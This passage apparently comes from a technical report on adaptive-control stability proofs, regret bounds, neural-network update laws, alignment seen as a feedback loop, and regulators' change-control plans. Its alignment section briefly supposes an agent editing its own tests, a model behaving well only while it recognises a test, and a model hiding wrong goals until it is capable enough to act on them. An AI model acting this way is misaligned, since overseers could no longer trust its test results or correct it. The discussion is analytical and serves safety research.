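The table shows where each assumption enters the scalar proof of the 1960s. The proof is for the plant dx/dt = ax + u, with control law u = −θx and update law dθ/dt = γx². For any θ* above a, V = x²/2 + (θ − θ*)²/(2γ) falls at the rate (θ* − a)x². The last column is a judgement based on cases such as OpenAI's and Cursor's, not on direct tests of the assumptions.

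| Assumption | Step of the proof that needs it | Does a language-model agent meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| The model contains the true plant | The equation dx/dt = (a − θ)x must be exact. An omitted effect η adds x·η to dV/dt | No. Nobody has reliable equations for users |
| The unknowns enter linearly | The terms containing θ must cancel | No. A network's output is not linear in its weights, and stored text is not a number |
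| The sign of the error is trustworthy | A larger θ must reduce x. If the control acts in reverse, a − θ becomes a + θ | Sometimes, as when code either runs or fails |
| Disturbances are bounded | A disturbance d adds x·d to dV/dt. Leakage limits the damage only if d has a limit | Partly. A developer can cap a numerical reward, but not the effect of one stored experience |
| The designer knows a safe set of parameters | With projection, discarding an update must not raise V, so the set must be convex and contain θ* | Only in part. The starting model is a known point, but nobody knows how far from it is safe |
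| The signals are persistently exciting | Boundedness does not need this. Parameter convergence does, because dV/dt contains no parameter error once x is zero | No. Users do not supply enough variety to determine billions of weights |

The cancellation depends on a known relation between the measured error and the parameter error, which Gaudio and colleagues call an error model. In the simplest case, the measured error is the parameter error multiplied by a signal the controller can measure. A user's thumbs-down has no such relation to the error in a model's weights. A training algorithm can calculate which small change in the weights would raise the reward on recorded examples, but not how far the weights are from good ones.

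A small change to the scalar example shows what happens without linearity. Let a = 1 and let the control be u = −θ²x, so that any θ above 1 or below −1 stabilises the plant. The corresponding gradient rule is dθ/dt = 2γθx². With θ* = 2, the same function V now gives

dV/dt = [−3 + (θ − 2)²]·x²

The squared term remains because the control is no longer linear in θ. V falls only while θ is between about 0.27 and 3.73, so the proof holds only near a good value of θ. If θ starts at exactly zero, the rule never changes it and x grows forever.

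Nonlinearity also complicates excitation. Suppose a network multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂. Doubling w₁ and halving w₂ leaves every output unchanged, so no data can determine the two weights separately. *Adaptive Control as an Information Gradient Flow* (2026) points out that such continuous weight symmetries can make the matrix that measures excitation singular, no matter how varied the data are. Isolated equivalents, such as θ = 2 and θ = −2 above, don't necessarily make the matrix singular, but they still mean there is no single true value to find. A developer who cares only about the network's outputs doesn't need the exact weights.

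The sign of a reward can change from right to wrong during training. In the preference-training runs without a drift controller, the judge's ratings rose for two epochs and then fell, even though the preference model stayed the same. A proof that assumes a fixed sign does not cover this reversal.

A safe set must contain parameters that work and exclude those that fail when the model omits part of the plant, such as values of θ above the actuator's limit. A ball around a released model's weights is convex and contains at least one model that works. But Shao and colleagues found that safety declined over just 200 steps of self-training, so staying close to the starting weights may not be enough. Projection is not defined for stored text, because there is no straight line between two sentences.

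### Regret bounds for linear plants

Much recent theory measures a learning controller by its regret, the extra loss it accumulates compared with a controller that had the best settings from the start. If regret grows more slowly than time, the average extra loss per step falls towards zero.

Gaudio and colleagues show that regret and the classical proof involve nearly the same integral. In the scalar plant, dθ/dt = γx², so the total squared error is the total rise in θ divided by γ. In the earlier example with a = 3, γ = 0.01 and a start at x = 1 and θ = 0, θ ends at about 6, so the total squared error is about 600 however long the controller runs. Averaged over a day, that is 0.007 per second. But x still peaks at 30, so a low average does not rule out a dangerous transient.

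The standard problem for regret is the linear-quadratic regulator. The plant moves in steps,

next x = A·x + B·u + noise

where x and u may be lists of numbers, and each step incurs a cost that is quadratic in both. The controller does not know the matrices A and B. If J* is the lowest achievable average cost, then

regret after T steps = total cost − T·J*

Many algorithms achieve regret of order √T, and a rough calculation shows why. Suppose the controller adds a test signal of variance s. Ignoring constants, the signal adds sT to the loss over T steps. The squared error in the estimates falls to about 1/(sT), which adds another 1/s over the same T steps. The total, sT + 1/s, is smallest at s = 1/√T, where it equals 2√T. For 10,000 steps this is 200, or 0.02 per step.

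A controller can learn faster when ordinary operation reveals enough information. *Controller Identifiability* (2026) studies the boundary between square-root and logarithmic regret, and distinguishes learning the whole plant from learning its best controller. Learning the best controller may require less information, because several plants can share the same one.

Regret bounds often require a controller that already stabilises the unknown plant, or rely on test signals to keep the loop stable. Fisher and Annaswamy (2025), in *Adapt and Stabilize, Then Learn and Optimize*, avoid both. Their controller adapts at every step but changes its reference dynamics only between periods, which grow progressively longer. They prove regret of order √T with high probability. They separately prove that, for any bounded command and without requiring excitation, the plant's state stays bounded in a statistical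 sense, so very large values are improbable.

The proof removes the need for an initial stabilising controller but keeps most of the classical assumptions in the table. The plant must still be linear and constant, with every state variable measured and noise that rarely takes extreme values. The designer must know convex sets containing the true parameters, and enough about B to rule out a reversed response. The control must also be able to act on all the unknown parts of the dynamics.

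In some applications, the plant must also stay within limits while the controller learns. Hutchinson, Jiang and Alizadeh (2026), in *Rate-Optimal Regret for the Safe Learning-based Control*, achieve regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, under such limits. Earlier work on plants with several variables had achieved regret of order T^(2/3). When T is 10,000, √T is 100 and T^(2/3) is about 464. Their algorithm chooses an optimistic policy and scales it back until it can verify that the policy is safe.

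The safety guarantee is probabilistic because the noise is unbounded. If each step must stay within the safety limit with probability 99.9 per cent, a run of 10,000 steps could still average ten violations. That might be acceptable for a building's temperature, but not for the separation between two aircraft.

Low regret implies stability in special cases. *Implications of Regret on Stability of Linear Dynamical Systems* (Karapetyan, Tsiamis and colleagues, 2022) proves this for linear plants under linear feedback. If regret grows at most linearly with the time horizon T for all the disturbances and costs considered, the closed loop is asymptotically stable. An unstable linear loop grows exponentially, so its cost would eventually exceed any linear bound.

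However, the cost must reflect every part of the state that grows. Karapetyan and colleagues give a counterexample with discounting, which gives later costs less weight. For example, suppose x grows by 2 per cent per step and each step is weighted 5 per cent less than the one before. The discounted squared error shrinks by about 1.2 per cent per step, so if x starts at 1, the total is only about 86. After 1,000 steps, however, x has reached about 400 million.

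Their theorem also assumes that the feedback gains do not depend on the plant's past states and commands. A schedule fixed in advance satisfies this condition, but an adaptive controller calculates its gains from that history, so it needs a separate stability proof like Fisher and Annaswamy's.

### Proofs for neural networks

Control engineers have also derived update laws for deep networks from Lyapunov functions. *LyLA-Therm* (2025) describes the general approach, in which a network adapts its weights in real time while it helps to control a plant, without needing training beforehand. The analysis approximates the network as linear in its weights near their current values:

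output with ideal weights = current output + gradient × weight error + remainder

The gradient term plays the role of the measured signal in the classical proof. The remainder grows roughly with the square of the weight error, like the leftover term in the θ² example. Designers use projection, leakage or similar limits to keep the remainder small enough that the proof still holds.

The usual guarantee is uniform ultimate boundedness, meaning that the error enters a bounded region within a finite time and stays there. LyLA-Therm proves a probabilistic version for both tracking and parameter errors. It adds random exploration to the weight updates and reduces it as learning progresses. *Closing the Loop Inside Neural Networks* (2025) instead adapts a single selected layer after a fault and bounds the tracking error. Its proof assumes that the layer has constant ideal weights that leave only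 a bounded approximation error, an assumption the paper calls standard in the field.

*Lyapunov-based Adaptive Transformer (LyAT) for Control of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems* (2025) extends the approach to transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The transformer in that work controls a plant that the designers describe with equations. A chatbot's plant includes its users, so the guarantee does not carry over to a chatbot just because it is also a transformer.

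Neural differential equations predict how a plant will move, and training compares a whole predicted trajectory with the measured one. Patil showed that the error still has the simple structure that the classical proof needs, even though the weights affect every moment of the prediction. The training gradient equals the weight error multiplied by a matrix that never turns it by more than 90 degrees, plus a remainder with a known bound.

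His theorem bounds the distance between the network's weights and the best weights in an allowed set. It applies to second-order plants, such as a pendulum, whose positions and velocities can be measured and whose response to the control is known. It assumes that the plant's motion stays bounded, which a separate stabilising controller can ensure. The theorem therefore covers learning a model of the plant, but not the stability of a controller that later uses that model.

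The predictions must also be short because the bounds contain the factor (e^(LT) − 1)/L, where T is the length of the predicted trajectory and L limits how quickly nearby trajectories can separate. If L is 1 per second, the factor is 0.105 for a 0.1-second prediction and 147 for a 5-second prediction.

Patil's main experiments used simulated plants and networks with 73 to 162 weights. No method he tested could learn to control a six-link swimmer with a 356-weight network in the time allowed. In a smaller test where he knew the correct weights, the weight error fell to 27 per cent of its initial value in the directions that the data excited, but the total weight error fell only to about 80 per cent. The network could therefore improve its predictions while most of the weight error remained. Learning stayed stable when he set the gains well below the levels the theorem requires, so violating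 the theorem's conditions does not show that a system will fail.

The convergence theorem of Galatolo and Lippi covers the loop between a controller and the data it produces. The loop converges exponentially near an equilibrium if the plant settles into a unique statistical pattern under each fixed controller. The theorem does not cover starting points far from equilibrium.

They verified every assumption for one example, which has a single state variable, x, and a controller with four adjustable weights. Reflecting walls keep x between −2 and 2 even if the controller is bad. In their simulations of such a system, weaker excitation slowed learning. Lowering the noise from 0.18 to 0.10 increased the time the slowest part of the weight error took to decay substantially from 2,300 steps to about 78,000.

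They also simulated a controller trained alongside a strong fixed controller and then deployed with a weaker one. Around zero, the new combination multiplied x by about 1.26 at each step, and the states gathered near 1.42 and −1.42. Further adaptation restored the intended behaviour. The walls made it possible to observe this recovery safely, but a real plant might have failed before it recovered.

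In another simulation, the researchers gave the controller too few terms to cancel the plant's nonlinearity exactly. Treating the data as fixed, they predicted that one weight would return to equilibrium at a rate proportional to 0.150. Including the controller's effect on the data raised this to 0.365, which matched the simulation. The difference corresponds to a feedback strength of ε = −1.4 in the one-parameter retraining example. The feedback therefore makes small updates converge faster, but completely refitting that weight after each change in the data would overshoot by more each time.

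### Alignment as a feedback-control problem

In *When control meets large language models*, Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026) present training on human feedback as a control loop in which the model is the system being controlled, human ratings are the signal and reinforcement learning is the controller. They also describe research on combining control theory with language models as fragmented, "with no unified framework".

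A developer could keep such a feedback loop running for as long as a model continues to learn, even if the model helps to build its own successors. Cruise control holds a car's speed without anyone having predicted every hill. Similarly, a developer who can detect and correct small departures from good behaviour may not need to specify that behaviour exactly in the first version.

Suppose D measures how far a model has departed from the intended behaviour. Each round of learning multiplies D by 1.1 and adds 1. Without correction, D exceeds 1,000 after 50 rounds. If the developer also subtracts 0.55 times the measured departure in each round, then

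next D = 1.1·D + 1 − 0.55·D

and D settles at 2.2. The developer does not need to know the number 1.1 exactly, because the correction works for a range of values.

This depends on four things:

- Sensors that detect departures, such as behavioural tests, simulated tasks and tools for interpreting the network's internal activity.
- Actuators that can correct them, such as further training, edits to the weights or changes to internal activity while the model runs.
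- A target precise enough for the developer to measure departures from it.
- A short enough delay between a departure, its detection and its correction.

In the toy model, the correction still works if measurements arrive two rounds late, but a delay of three rounds makes D oscillate with growing amplitude. Reducing the correction from 0.55 to 0.3 restores stability, but D then settles at 5 instead of 2.2. Unlike an aircraft's designer, an AI developer can pause the learning until the test results arrive. This removes the delay between rounds, but not the delay in discovering harm that takes months to appear.

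Sudden changes are harder to handle. A small update may make a model's behaviour jump, as when one refund and its high rating changed the customer-service agent's policy. In the toy model, a single jump of 50 shrinks to about 2.5 after five rounds, so feedback can bring behaviour back after a jump if the same correction still works. The developer also has to keep the model out of use during those rounds.

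A new capability might change how the system responds to correction. If a model became better at extending its own unwanted behaviour, the multiplier of 1.1 might rise to 1.6. The same correction would leave a net multiplier of 1.05, so D would grow. A developer who relied on trends from earlier rounds would have no warning. Stronger corrections might help, but choosing their strength while the system changes is an adaptive-control problem too.

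The tests, which act as the loop's sensors, may be its weakest part. An agent may be able to edit its own tests, as in Lin and colleagues' design, and a capable model might recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts. If the tests detect only 10 per cent of D, the toy loop's net multiplier is 1.1 − 0.055 = 1.045, so D grows indefinitely while the reported departure stays at a tenth of its true size. The toy loop is stable only if the tests detect more than about 18 per cent of D.

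The problem may also be present from the start. A model could have the wrong goals but cooperate while it is too weak to gain anything by resisting. The controller would then have no drift to correct, and tests would not detect the problem until the model was capable enough to act differently. Access to the network's weights and internal activity might help, because developers can inspect an AI system far more completely than engineers can inspect most plants. But developers would still need a way to measure the model's goals from that data, and corrections based on a poor measurement may teach the model only to satisfy the measurement.

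Even if developers had a good measure of how far a model had departed from its target, control theory would still be useful. Training the model to reduce that departure would create a feedback loop, and the usual limits on delay and correction strength would apply. Control theory can help developers decide how quickly to update, how strongly to correct and when to pause. It cannot supply the target or a way to measure departures from it, and most of the difficulty of alignment lies in finding these.

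### Regulatory limits on learning after approval

Regulators can require safeguards without requiring a stability proof. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows the maker of an AI-enabled medical device to submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make the planned changes without a new application for each one. The final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), replaced a December 2024 version and, like other FDA guidance, is not legally binding.

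According to Healthcare Dive, a plan has three parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for checking that the device remains safe and effective, and an assessment of the benefits and risks. The manufacturer should state whether updates will be automatic or manual, and whether they will be the same for every device or differ by site. The changes must stay within the device's intended use. The guidance also explains when a change still requires a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The law firm Ropes & Gray (2024) considers the plans particularly useful for devices designed to evolve over time.

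The plan resembles projection in that it sets limits before learning begins. These limits usually apply to tested performance rather than to the weights, so the protection they give depends on the quality of the tests. Suppose a plan allows a new version of a cancer detector if it finds at least 92 per cent of cancers in a test of 200 cases. A version whose true rate is 90 per cent has about a one in five chance of passing. If the manufacturer tests ten such versions, each on 200 new cases, the chance that at least one passes is about 90 per cent. A plan for frequent updates therefore needs stricter statistical criteria than a plan for one update.

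Other regulators are considering the same approach. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, in which national regulators coordinate their rules, finalised *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026). According to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*, the document sets out principles for regulators developing their own rules and lists what manufacturers' plans should contain.

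Rules for devices based on generative AI, which includes language models, are less settled. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper asking for comments on how to assess such devices before approval and monitor them afterwards. The paper had received more than 500 comments when RAPS published *GenAI*, and their advice differed widely.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also allows for changes agreed in advance. Under Article 43, a high-risk system that continues to learn does not need a new conformity assessment for changes that its provider specified and documented at the first one. Article 15 requires developers of such systems to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence future inputs. This addresses the kind of loop that Perdomo and colleagues studied, but the Act sets no mathematical condition for convergence like theirs. These duties were originally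 due to apply to many high-risk systems from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay.

Aviation regulators have been more cautious about learning during operation. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers models that developers train beforehand and freeze for approval, not models that learn in flight. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety likewise separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in use, from "learning" AI, which continues to change. Under the European approach, a manufacturer can still improve a model with data from earlier flights, but must get the retrained model approved as a new version.
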